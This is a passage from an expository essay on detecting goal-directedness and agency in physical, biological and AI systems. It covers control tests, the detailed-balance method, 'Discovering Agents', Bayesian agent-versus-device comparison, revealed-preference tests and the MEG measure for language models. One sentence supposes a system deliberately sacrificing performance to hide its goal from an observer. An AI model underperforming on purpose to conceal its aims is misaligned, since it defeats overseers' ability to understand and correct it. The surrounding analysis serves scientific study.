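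Willett and colleagues then built a model that received the demonstrator's movements and acted only to keep the knot near a target point. Its pen movements correlated with the volunteer's at 0.98, with a typical error of about 3% of the volunteer's range of movement. The model also drew the kangaroos, although it had no goal of drawing anything. It fitted best when the target was slightly away from the dot, which Willett and colleagues attribute to the volunteer's angle of view.

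The close fit shows that the drawing could be a side effect, but it doesn't rule out every other goal. Keeping the knot still requires the volunteer's pen to move in the opposite direction from the demonstrator's, so a volunteer who only wanted to mirror the demonstrator would have made much the same movements. An experimenter could distinguish these two goals by making the volunteer's half of the band half as stiff. Someone controlling the knot would then have to move the pen twice as far, while someone mirroring the demonstrator would move it the same distance as before.

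Marken's *Just Following Instructions* gives another case where the choice of disturbance matters. A person adjusts the size of a disk on a screen while other disks surround it. As long as the surrounding disks stay the same, the person appears to be controlling the disk's size. When they change, it becomes clear that the person is controlling the relation between the disk and its surroundings. So a variable can pass the test without being the real goal if none of the experimenter's disturbances would separate the two.

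### Whether the motion needs energy

A marble in a bowl also resists a push, so resisting a disturbance isn't enough to show that a system is pursuing a goal. Unlike the marble, though, the volunteer uses energy to make each correction. Biophysicists have developed ways to detect such energy use in movements that look like random jostling by water molecules.

Martin, Hudspeth and Jülicher (2001), in *Comparison of a hair bundle's spontaneous oscillations with its response*, studied hair bundles, the tiny structures that detect movement in a bullfrog's inner ear. Many sway without any stimulus. One swayed about eight times a second, with a typical displacement of 28 nanometres. Hair bundles become much softer over the small range of movement in which their channels open and close, so the swaying could have been the passive motion of a very floppy structure, even though it looks like the work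 of a motor.

To find out, the team used the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which links how much a system moves by itself to how it responds to a small push. For a passive system at temperature T,

C(ω) = 2k<sub>B</sub>T χ″(ω) ÷ ω.

Here C(ω) is the strength of the spontaneous movement at frequency ω, χ″(ω) is the part of the response that absorbs energy from the push, and k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The theorem holds for any system in thermal equilibrium, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how the hair bundle works.

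The team attached a thin glass fibre to the top of the bundle and used it to record the spontaneous movement and to push the bundle back and forth. They then calculated the temperature at which the two measurements would have satisfied the theorem. For a passive bundle, this "effective temperature" would equal the real temperature at every frequency. For the swaying bundle, it differed at every frequency they measured. At the highest frequencies it was about four times the real temperature, or roughly 900 °C. Below about eight cycles per second it was negative, because the bundle was giving energy to the fibre instead of absorbing it. A second bundle that did not sway markedly had an effective temperature close to the real one throughout, so its small movements were consistent with passive jostling.

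The measurement also excluded one kind of motor. In one early hypothesis, the ear's active process cancels friction by producing a force proportional to velocity. Martin and colleagues point out that such a force would have changed the sign of a different part of the response from the one that changed in the measurement. *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (Gnesotto, Mura and colleagues, 2017) reports that physicists disagree about what an effective temperature means. A driven system doesn't in general behave like a hotter passive system, so the effective temperature is best understood as a measure of how badly the passive explanation fails.

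The hair-bundle test requires a push, but *Broken detailed balance at mesoscopic scales in active biological systems* (Battle, Broedersz and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that needs only a recording. It relies on detailed balance, the principle that in thermal equilibrium each change from one arrangement to another is as frequent as the reverse change. Suppose a structure has three shapes, A, B and C, and spends a third of its time in each. If it changes from A to B 6,000 times and from B to A only 4,000 times, with the same imbalance from B to C and from C to A, it is circulating through the three shapes, so it is not in equilibrium. Snapshots in no particular order would not reveal this, because each shape is equally common.

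For a real structure, the experimenter describes each video frame by a few numbers, such as an angle and a curvature, and plots them as a point. The experimenter then divides the plot into boxes and counts how often the point crosses each boundary in each direction. The difference between the two counts, divided by the length of the recording, is the probability current across that boundary. A short recording will show some imbalance by chance, so the experimenter estimates the margin of error by repeatedly resampling the recorded crossings. If the crossings in the example with three shapes were independent, 60 against 40 would be only two standard deviations from balance, while 6,000 against 4,000 would be 20.

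Battle and colleagues first tested the method on a flagellum, the whip-like tail of a single-celled alga. It beats regularly, so the circulation they found was expected. They also studied primary cilia, hair-like structures on kidney cells. *Large-scale violation of detailed balance in biological systems* describes the cilia's movements as difficult to distinguish from random jostling, but the plot of angle against curvature still showed significant circulation.

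Gnesotto and colleagues use a simple model to show how a recording can miss this circulation. Springs connect two beads to each other and to fixed walls, and one bead's surroundings are five times as hot as the other's. In this model, either bead's movements on their own look like ordinary jostling and have exactly the same statistics forwards and backwards in time. Plotting the two positions against each other reveals the circulation. An observer who tracks the wrong variables could therefore miss it, and some driven systems do obey detailed balance at large scales. An observer can also make the opposite mistake, because a weight jostling on a spring in thermal equilibrium circulates in a plot of position against velocity. The method therefore has to use only positions and shapes.

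*Time Irreversibility and Criticality in the Motility of a Flagellate Microorganism* (Wan and Goldstein, 2018) applies the same idea to a whole swimming organism, an alga with eight flagella. The alga switches between swimming forwards, resting, and sudden "shocks" in which its flagella reverse their beat. These switches also form cycles that occur more often in one direction than the other.

However, a system can use energy without optimising. The two beads circulate because heat flows from the hot surroundings to the cold ones, but nothing steers them towards a target. A candle flame also consumes fuel without correcting anything. Conversely, a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl can count as an optimising system in the broad sense, though it has no motor or fuel. These methods can still rule out a part in complete thermal equilibrium as the source of sustained corrections, because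 such a part can't keep doing work on its surroundings.

### Pushing and disconnecting the reactor

The cooling tea and the controlled reactor had the same temperature curve, dx/dt = −2x. Suppose that an experimenter now disturbs both by adding heat at a constant rate d. In each case,

dx/dt = −2x + d,

and the temperature settles where the right-hand side is zero, at x = d/2. The two curves are still identical, so a constant push does not distinguish between the systems if the experimenter measures only temperature.

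The experimenter would learn more by measuring the control system's output. At x = d/2, the system is removing heat at a rate of 1.5d, which cancels both the experimenter's push and the extra 0.5d that the hotter reaction produces. The tea has no separate output that varies in this way. Powers's test therefore works better if the experimenter can identify what is cancelling the push.

The temperature alone would distinguish the two if the reactor used integral feedback, which adds up the error over time and keeps increasing the correction until the error is gone. Let z be this accumulated correction, so that

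dx/dt = −2x − z + d, and dz/dt = x.

The temperature can settle only when x is zero, because z keeps changing until then. At that point z equals d and cancels the push. If both systems start at x = 0, the reactor's temperature rises to about 0.37d after one unit of time, falls to about 0.03d after five, and continues towards zero. The tea settles at d/2. But integral feedback would also have changed the original curve. Starting from a difference of 8 with no push, the reactor would overshoot its target and reach −1.08 before returning, so an observer could have distinguished it from the tea without an experiment.

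Even a complete return to the target doesn't require a control system. Applying a constant force to a weight on a damped spring sets the weight moving, but its speed returns to exactly zero once the spring has stretched far enough to balance the force. The equations can be identical to those of the reactor with integral feedback, with the weight's speed replacing x and the spring's pull replacing z.

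Disconnecting the original reactor's control system gives a much clearer result. The equation becomes dx/dt = x, so an initial difference of 0.1 grows to about 2 after three units of time. The tea has no control system to disconnect, and the same difference decays to about 0.0002. But the difference does not always grow when a control system is disconnected. A milder reactor might cool by itself at a rate of x, with a control system that removes heat at the same rate. It would also follow dx/dt = −2x, but without the control system it would still cool at half the rate.

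Nor does disconnecting a part show what the part is for. Perfect insulation would stop the tea from cooling, just as filling in a crater would stop the probes from gathering. A mechanism intervention of a different kind leaves the control system connected but reverses the effect of its output, so that the command to remove heat adds heat instead. The reactor then follows

dx/dt = x + 3x = 4x.

When the control's effect is reversed, a difference of 0.1 grows to about 5.5 after one unit of time, compared with 0.27 without control. The control system corrects errors only while its output has its usual effect. A human operator who noticed that the cooling lever was heating the reactor would presumably pull it the other way.

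### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the available information. This definition is narrower than that of an optimising system, and it doesn't require the observer to know beforehand the agent's goals or which part of the system makes decisions.

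Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise it is in the left-hand square. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

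0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If the mouse chooses left, the probability is 0.3. A mouse that always goes right therefore does as well as possible. But it might go right because of the cheese, or it might turn right regardless of the cheese, and no number of recordings under the same conditions could distinguish the two explanations.

The experimenter can separate them by changing where the cheese usually is, how the ice affects movement, or both.

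| Moves in the chosen direction | Cheese on the right | Finds cheese by choosing right | Finds cheese by choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A mouse that wants the cheese should choose right, left, left and right in these four conditions. The last condition is useful because a mouse that followed the cheese but ignored the ice would choose left.

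The mouse has to be able to learn about a rule change, so the experimenter has to keep the new conditions in place over many trials and wait until the mouse's behaviour settles. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has chosen, is only a disturbance, and even a perfect agent couldn't have allowed for it. The rule change also has to affect which choice is best. If the probability of cheese on the right rose from 0.9 to 0.95, an agent would have no reason to do anything differently.

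### From experiments to a map of agents

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure for systems that may contain several agents or none. The experimenter first lists the variables, which in the example are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a mechanism, which determines how it depends on the others. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, for the position it is the slipperiness of the ice, and for getting the cheese it is where the cheese usually is.

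The first of three algorithms maps what influences what, including influences between mechanisms. It holds all but two variables or mechanisms fixed, changes one of the two, and draws an arrow if the other responds. In the example, arrows run from the ice and the usual position of the cheese to the mouse's policy.

This algorithm also separates what an agent wants for its own sake from what is only useful to it. Suppose the mouse gets cheese at random, wherever it goes. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The mouse should also stop adjusting to where the cheese usually is if its choice no longer affects where it goes. If it kept switching sides, it would be responding to something other than the consequences of its choice. An arrow that passes both tests is called "terminal", and the only one here runs from the cheese to the policy.

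The second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to label decisions and goals. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads to its mechanism, and a goal if one leads from its mechanism. Decisions and goals connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The third algorithm instead starts with a diagram of agents, decisions and goals, and predicts which mechanisms should respond to which.

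Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together produce the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- every agent has at least one decision that affects one of its goals, and separate agents don't have connected goals and decisions;
- agents always make the best choice available, whatever the experimenter changes;
- an agent that is indifferent between several policies always breaks the tie in the same way;
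- only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading to them;
- the experimenter can make any variable depend in any deterministic way on the variables that influence it.

The assumption that agents make the best choices is demanding, since real mice make mistakes and learn slowly, but it matters mainly for the guarantee. Kenton and colleagues show that the procedure can find a decision under weaker conditions, as long as some available change alters the agent's best policy and the agent can respond. Under these conditions, it may also wrongly label other things as decisions.

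The number of experiments is a practical obstacle. The mouse example has three variables and three mechanisms. Even if each had only two settings, the first step could require 192 combinations of interventions, and many of them would require the mouse to learn again from scratch. With ten variables and ten mechanisms, the number would be over ten million. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient methods exist, though these usually require further assumptions. They expect the procedure to be most useful in software, where experiments are easy to run. An experimenter can also check a diagram by working through the interventions as a thought experiment.

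They use it this way to examine a proposal for content recommendation. To avoid rewarding a system for changing people's opinions, the designers train it to maximise the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks. But if the model is built from data on past users' reactions, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would change the predictions, and so the system's policy. A map that includes mechanisms shows this connection, which the usual diagram leaves out.

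### Rocks, thermostats and policies that no longer learn

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as any agent could. Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent, because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. They use this case against the agents-and-devices method, which uses only a system's actual behaviour. They also consider Flint's proposal to look for systems that someone could redirect towards a different target. They point out that changing almost any variable alters the outcome, so it isn't clear how redirection would identify the decisions.

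A thermostat fails for the same reason as the reactor's control system. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would turn the cooler on when the room was cold and make the room colder. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one.

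"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trying actions and receiving rewards. During training, the policy would adapt if actions had different effects, so the training process counts as an agent. The finished policy usually does not, because it is generally fixed once learning stops.

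A finished policy can still reach its target from many starting states and recover from many disturbances, so it can be an optimiser in the sense used so far without meeting this definition of an agent. A chess program that examines possible moves but relies on fixed rules stored in its code is harder to classify. If someone changes how knights move without updating the program, it will keep planning with the old rules. It selects moves for their predicted consequences, but its predictions are wrong and it can't correct them. If it read the rules from a file that the experimenter could edit, it would adapt immediately. So a failure to adapt may mean that a system doesn't select actions for their consequences, or only that the part that does so didn't receive information about the change.

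Reaching the new optimum can also mislead, if the experimenter's change acts on the behaviour directly. Suppose an electric current divides between two wires, and the left wire has a third of the right wire's resistance. Three-quarters of the current goes left, the division that produces the least heat. If the experimenter swaps the wires, three-quarters goes right, and the heat is again as low as possible. The current appears to follow the optimum as the mouse follows the cheese, because the resistances determine both how the current divides and how much heat results. To change the heat without changing the resistances, the experimenter could add a separate heater that becomes hotter as more current flows left. Sending more current to the right would then reduce the total heat, but the current would continue to divide as before.

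Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that only decisions have mechanisms that respond in the relevant way. This is often reasonable, since physical laws don't usually adapt to their consequences. For example, the relation between altitude and air temperature doesn't depend on what people use the air for. But someone trying to find out whether an unfamiliar system contains an agent can't assume this, and has to check that the intervention changed only the effects of the behaviour.

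Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the second algorithm also makes errors when agents have shared or indirect goals. If a robot and a person want the same outcome, the algorithm groups their decisions as those of a single agent. If one agent's choice directly affects only another agent's reward, and its own reward depends on how the other responds, the algorithm may miss the first agent's decision and goal. Kenton and colleagues think that in both cases the map of mechanisms is correct and the error occurs when the algorithm turns it into a diagram of agents.

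The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If nobody records whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse's position will appear to be its goal. The level of detail matters too. In an actor-critic system, a form of reinforcement learning, one component chooses actions and another predicts their rewards. Kenton and colleagues find two agents when they describe such a system in detail. The actor's goal is to follow the critic's advice, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. When they leave out the internal variables, they find a single agent whose goal is reward. They regard both descriptions as accurate, so a count of the agents in a system makes sense only relative to a chosen set of variables.

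## Comparing a goal-based explanation with a mechanical one

An observer who can't change a system's rules can still compare how well two explanations, one with a goal and one without, predict its recorded behaviour. The best-known version of this idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In what he calls the physical stance, people predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. In the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett holds that they are justified in attributing a goal to it when doing so helps them predict its behaviour.

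Yudkowsky's entry *Optimization* applies a similar standard. Its May 2026 version describes optimisation as a viewpoint worth taking when the easiest way to predict an outcome is to suppose that something has forced it towards a target. For example, an opponent of the chess program Stockfish can be confident that it will win without knowing where it will move next. Anyone who could reliably predict its moves could play as well as it does. By contrast, the best way to predict where a ball rolling down a complicated mountain will stop is to follow its motion from slope to slope until it gets stuck in a pit. Someone who assumed that the ball was trying to reach the bottom would wrongly expect it to go round the pits.

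A marble in a smooth bowl is harder to classify. The goal-based and mechanical explanations both predict that it will stop at the bottom, but the goal-based one requires less calculation. An observer who judges explanations only by how easily they predict the final state would therefore count the marble as an optimiser. A stricter comparison also considers how well each explanation predicts the marble's route, and counts the assumptions each one needs against it.

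### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. It describes a device by its output for each input. It describes an agent by its goal, and assumes that the agent usually takes the best available action for reaching that goal.

Three of Dennett's examples illustrate the difference. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The network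 therefore looks like an agent by this standard, although after training it would not adapt to a change in the rules.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to its last move and to what is in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons, giving 24 possible situations. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device or an agent may deviate from its usual behaviour, at a rate the observer doesn't know.

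The observer starts with a probability of one half for each kind of explanation. Let A be the probability of the recorded moves averaged over all the agents, and D their probability averaged over all the devices. Then, by Bayes' rule,

P(agent, given the moves) = A ÷ (A + D).

Suppose the triangle takes ten steps in a straight line to a balloon, and only one move is best at each step. An agent with that goal and an error rate of ε would make all ten moves with probability (1 − ε)<sup>10</sup>. Averaged over all error rates from 0 to 1, that probability is 1/11. A is at least 1/44, because this goal is one of four equally likely ones and the other three can only add to the total.

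A device in the same situation throughout has no preferred direction to begin with, so its first move has a probability of 1/4. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, and the probabilities continue 2/5, 3/6 and so on up to 10/13. Multiplying all ten gives

D = 6/1716 = 1/286.

The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least (1/44) ÷ (1/44 + 1/286), or about 0.87. If the situation changes along the way, perhaps because the triangle faces the balloon instead of an empty cell at the last step, the observer has less evidence about how a device would act there, so D is smaller and the probability of an agent is higher.

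The same ten moves can give a much lower probability of an agent if more routes reach the goal equally well. Suppose that the balloon is ten cells to the right and ten cells down, on open ground, and the observer sees only the first ten moves, all to the right. Moving down would have been just as good each time, so the probability that an agent would make all the observed moves halves with each step. If the moves don't fit any other balloon better, the probability that they came from an agent is only about 0.6%.

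The answer also depends on which devices the observer considers. The calculation so far gives no special weight to a device that picks a direction at random and keeps going that way. If the observer gave this device a tenth of the prior for devices, D would be at least 1/40 for the straight walk to the balloon, and the probability of an agent would fall from 0.87 to about 0.45. A glass bead sinking in water also keeps moving in one direction, so an observer of unfamiliar objects would have good reason to include this device.

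### What the method makes of different routes

Orseau and colleagues report how well each explanation accounts for several routes. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, in nats, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Route | As a device | As an agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 250 million to 1 for a device |
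| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | At least 30 million to 1 for a device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

(Their printed odds for turning at each wall don't match the other two figures in that row, which would give far longer odds for a device.)

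The route to the blue balloon shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient. The balloon was hard to reach, and a simple reactive rule would have been unlikely to produce even a wasteful route to it. The wall-following triangle is a more doubtful case. It might be described as avoiding walls, but that was not one of the four goals. Adding that goal would probably not have helped much, because the triangle usually has several moves that avoid a wall, and the goal doesn't predict which one it will make.

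When the moves are random, the method gives a 92% probability of a device, but only because the devices fit the moves better than the agents do. An explanation in which all four moves are always equally likely would score 138.6 nats, better than either. An observer who wanted to detect aimless behaviour would have to include this explanation as a third possibility.

People often change their minds, so Orseau and colleagues also allow agents to switch goals. The probability of a switch at step t is 1/(t + 1), which makes switches rare late in a long route. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to another. Agents with a fixed goal scored 92.1 nats, compared with 64.5 for devices, which favoured the device explanation by odds of about a trillion to one. Agents that could switch scored 30.3, which favoured the agent explanation by even longer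 odds. This result seems right, but it came from changing the observer's assumptions, not from new evidence about the triangle.

A more ambitious version would include every device that a computer program can describe, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of program. This avoids choosing a list of devices by hand. But a program can contain a general-purpose planner, which turns any goal into behaviour. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, any agent can also be described as a device, and that description is at most about 1,000 bits longer than its description as an agent. The evidence for an agent can therefore never exceed about 1,000 bits, however long the observer watches, and this limit depends on the programming language.

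Giving less weight to slow programs reduces this problem, because planning takes a lot of computation. However, the method does not penalise agents for the computation they use to plan, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by squaring the prior weight of each goal. A goal that takes 10 bits to describe would then start with a weight of about one in a million instead of one in a thousand. They offer this only as an example, and it is hard to see what would make one correction right and another wrong.

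Kenton and colleagues also object that this comparison fails for very simple systems. If a system only ever makes one choice between left and right, its behaviour takes about one bit to describe, and no goal-based description can be shorter. Comparing the lengths of the descriptions then can't show whether the system has a goal, but an experimenter could still check whether it would choose differently if its choice had different consequences.

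### Does any goal fit?

Economists have worked on a related problem since the 1930s. They test whether a person's purchases at various prices are consistent with any stable preference. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses such tests to find out whether a machine is maximising a utility function, treating the machine's choices as the purchases and the conditions in which it makes them as the prices.

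A utility maximiser, in this sense, always picks the affordable option with the highest utility, and more of any good always gives it higher utility. Two days of shopping can show that someone is not a utility maximiser. Suppose a shopper spends 5 coins each day. On Monday an apple costs 1 coin and a pear costs 2, and the shopper buys one apple and two pears. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys two apples and one pear.

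| Basket | Cost on Monday | Cost on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| One apple, two pears (bought on Monday) | 5 | 4 |
| Two apples, one pear (bought on Tuesday) | 4 | 5 |

On each day, the shopper could have bought the other day's basket and had a coin left over for another piece of fruit, an apple on Monday or a pear on Tuesday. A utility function that explained both choices would therefore have to give each basket a higher utility than the other, which is impossible.

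The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that contradictions of this kind, which may involve a longer cycle of choices, are the only obstacle. If a finite series of choices contains none, some utility function explains it. An equivalent condition is that the observer can find a number φ<sub>k</sub> and a positive number λ<sub>k</sub> for each choice k, such that every pair of choices k and s satisfies

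φ<sub>s</sub> − φ<sub>k</sub> ≤ λ<sub>k</sub> × (cost of basket s − cost of basket k, both at the prices for choice k).

φ<sub>k</sub> is the utility of basket k, and λ<sub>k</sub> is roughly the extra utility that one more coin would have bought. For the shopper, both cost differences are −1, so one inequality requires Tuesday's basket to have less utility than Monday's, and the other requires the reverse. A computer can check these inequalities quickly even for a long series, without assuming a form for the utility function.

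Failing the test is informative, but passing it is weak evidence of a goal. A shopper who divided the 5 coins between apples and pears completely at random each day would pass eight times out of nine, because a shopper fails only by spending less than a third of the money on the cheaper fruit on both days. If prices stay the same and only the budget changes, everyone who spends the whole budget passes. A program that always spends half its money on each fruit passes at any prices, because that rule also maximises the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears. The test therefore can't show whether the program is pursuing a goal or following a fixed rule.

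Passing also leaves the goal uncertain. Any transformation of the utility function that preserves its ranking fits equally well, and many different rankings usually fit too. Krishnamurthy therefore recommends estimating a set of possible utility functions, which the observer can use to predict the range of choices at new prices.

The test ignores the order of the choices because it assumes that the utility function stays the same. A shopper whose tastes changed overnight might fail the test despite pursuing a goal on both days. *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media* (2016) extends the method to look for when the utility function changed. The extra freedom makes a goal-based explanation easier to find, as it does with agents that can switch goals. Allowing the shopper one change of tastes would explain any two purchases.

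### A radar that may be maximising something

Krishnamurthy's main example is a radar that follows several drones. The drones' operators want to know whether the radar is "cognitive", meaning that it adapts to maximise some utility. Each drone can estimate its share of the radar's time, which serves as the quantity bought. How precisely the radar can already predict that drone's position serves as the price. The operators can change the prices by changing how the drones manoeuvre, so they are running an experiment rather than only observing.

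Their measurements contain errors, and a small error could make a perfect maximiser fail Afriat's test. To allow for this, they relax the cost differences by the smallest amount that gives the inequalities a solution. They then simulate the measurement errors many times to see how often errors alone could produce a discrepancy that large. If this happens less often than a chosen threshold, such as 5%, they conclude that the radar is not a maximiser.

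In the fruit example, the necessary relaxation is exactly one coin. Suppose someone recorded the shopper's purchases with independent, normally distributed errors. If the typical error was a tenth of a fruit, errors would produce a one-coin discrepancy less than 0.2% of the time, and the observer would conclude that the shopper was not maximising. If the typical error was half a fruit, errors would produce that discrepancy about half the time, so the shopper would pass as a maximiser. Less accurate measurements therefore make it easier for a system to pass.

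Krishnamurthy proves that, with a threshold of 5%, the detector will wrongly reject a true maximiser at most 5% of the time. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) gives a similar guarantee and also covers errors in the radar's measurements of the drones. This guarantee does not limit how often the observer accepts a system that isn't maximising anything. That error is more serious for someone trying to find optimisers without being misled by ordinary physics. Krishnamurthy proposes to make it less common by adjusting the manoeuvres over repeated trials, in effect searching for prices at which a non-maximiser's choices are most likely to be inconsistent with maximisation.

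Failing the test doesn't rule out a goal either. People make occasional mistakes, so economists have devised scores for how close a series of choices comes to passing. One is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with each other, which is a half for the shopper. Another is the share of the budget that remains after the observer treats just enough of it as wasted to make the choices consistent. The shopper scores 0.8 on this, because each basket was available for 4 coins on the day the shopper spent 5 on the other. A radar could also deliberately sacrifice a little performance to hide what it is maximising, and an observer who relied on consistency would then miss its goal.

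### How much a goal helps prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a graded measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), on Dennett's idea. On this measure, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it maximises that function, perhaps imperfectly, helps to predict its actions.

To calculate it, the observer needs a prediction for every level of competence, since an agent may be bad at reaching its goal. For each average utility that is achievable, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, the resulting policy q chooses each action with a probability proportional to

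e<sup>β × expected utility of the action</sup>.

When β is zero, all actions are equally likely. As β increases, the policy chooses the best action more and more reliably, and when β is negative it favours the worst. The observer chooses the β that best predicts the system's behaviour and compares this prediction with a random guess among the n available actions:

MEG = the highest average, over all β, of ln q(action taken) − ln(1/n).

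For a system that makes several decisions, the observer adds up the terms for each decision before taking the average.

Suppose a mouse sees whether some cheese is on its left or right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the best β is ln 2, which predicts exactly this behaviour. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. For a random guess it is −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two actions.

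MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. If the mouse went towards the cheese on 16 of 20 trials, the best-fitting policy would make the record about 47 times as probable as random choice would. Short records call for more caution than the paper suggests. It describes the average over recorded trajectories as an unbiased estimate of MEG, but the observer picks the β that best fits those same trajectories. A single recorded choice always fits some β perfectly, so it scores 0.69 even if the mouse chose at random.

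Multiplying the utility by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. The number can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, though they note that an observer could give the score a negative sign for failure. The score is zero for any outcome that the system's actions can't affect.

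If the observer doesn't know the goal, they can try every utility function in some class and keep the highest score. They also don't have to wait for a long plan to finish. Suppose the mouse's actions today can affect next week's cheese only through tomorrow's state. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse must then score at least as highly for some utility function of tomorrow's state as for any utility function of next week's cheese. This makes it easier to detect early that the mouse is pursuing a goal, but harder to tell whether that goal is the cheese or only a step towards it.

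### Tests on a cliff, and on language models

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other without stepping on the cliff that runs between them. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes it up one square. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else.

In one experiment, random choices replaced between 10% and 90% of an optimal agent's choices. MEG fell as the behaviour became more random, both for the true reward and for the best reward that a small neural network could find. In another experiment, the agent stayed optimal but the task became easier, because the goal grew from one square to as many as four along each edge of its corner. MEG for the true reward fell, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. But MEG for the best reward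 the network could find stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted its route better than the real goal did.

So the goal that scores highest may not be the goal the designers gave the agent. The measure can also give a high score to something with no goal. If a marble on a slope could roll left or right, and the observer labelled its direction as a decision and its height as the outcome, the marble would score 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. MEG compares the goal only with random choice, and not with mechanical explanations like the devices in the method of Orseau and colleagues. The observer therefore has to rule out causes such as gravity before labelling a movement as a decision.

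MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. Any deterministic system gets the highest possible score if the observer treats the system's own actions as the outcome it cares about, because some utility function always rewards exactly those actions. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative. If the observer leaves out the variable the system really pursues, the score can be misleadingly low. The calculation also requires running alternative policies in the system's environment, so it cannot be done from a recording alone.

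A low score can also result from lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by comparing an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities. It tests language models on tasks such as building a tower from blocks of different heights. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its capabilities allowed, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 by making the best use of its poor measurements. A score above 1 would mean the experimenters had underestimated the model's capabilities.

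*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports how often language models choose an optimal move when navigating a grid. They did so less often in larger grids and in grids with more obstacles, and their choices also became more random and differed more from an optimal agent's. Distance from the goal mattered mainly in the larger grids. The models may have pursued the goal less in harder grids, or they may have found the routes harder to work out. Counting optimal moves can't distinguish these explanations without a separate measurement of the models' ability.

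### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Every method here requires the observer to first choose a list of devices, a set of goods or a variable to call the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

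Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples concern goals that behaviour can't affect. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese can't do better than one wandering at random. The mouse's choices also make no difference if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG is zero in both cases, as long as the route itself has no value. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and zero seems correct when there is no cheese, since the mouse's route then provides no evidence of its interest in cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard regard these as technical problems that would be easy to fix.

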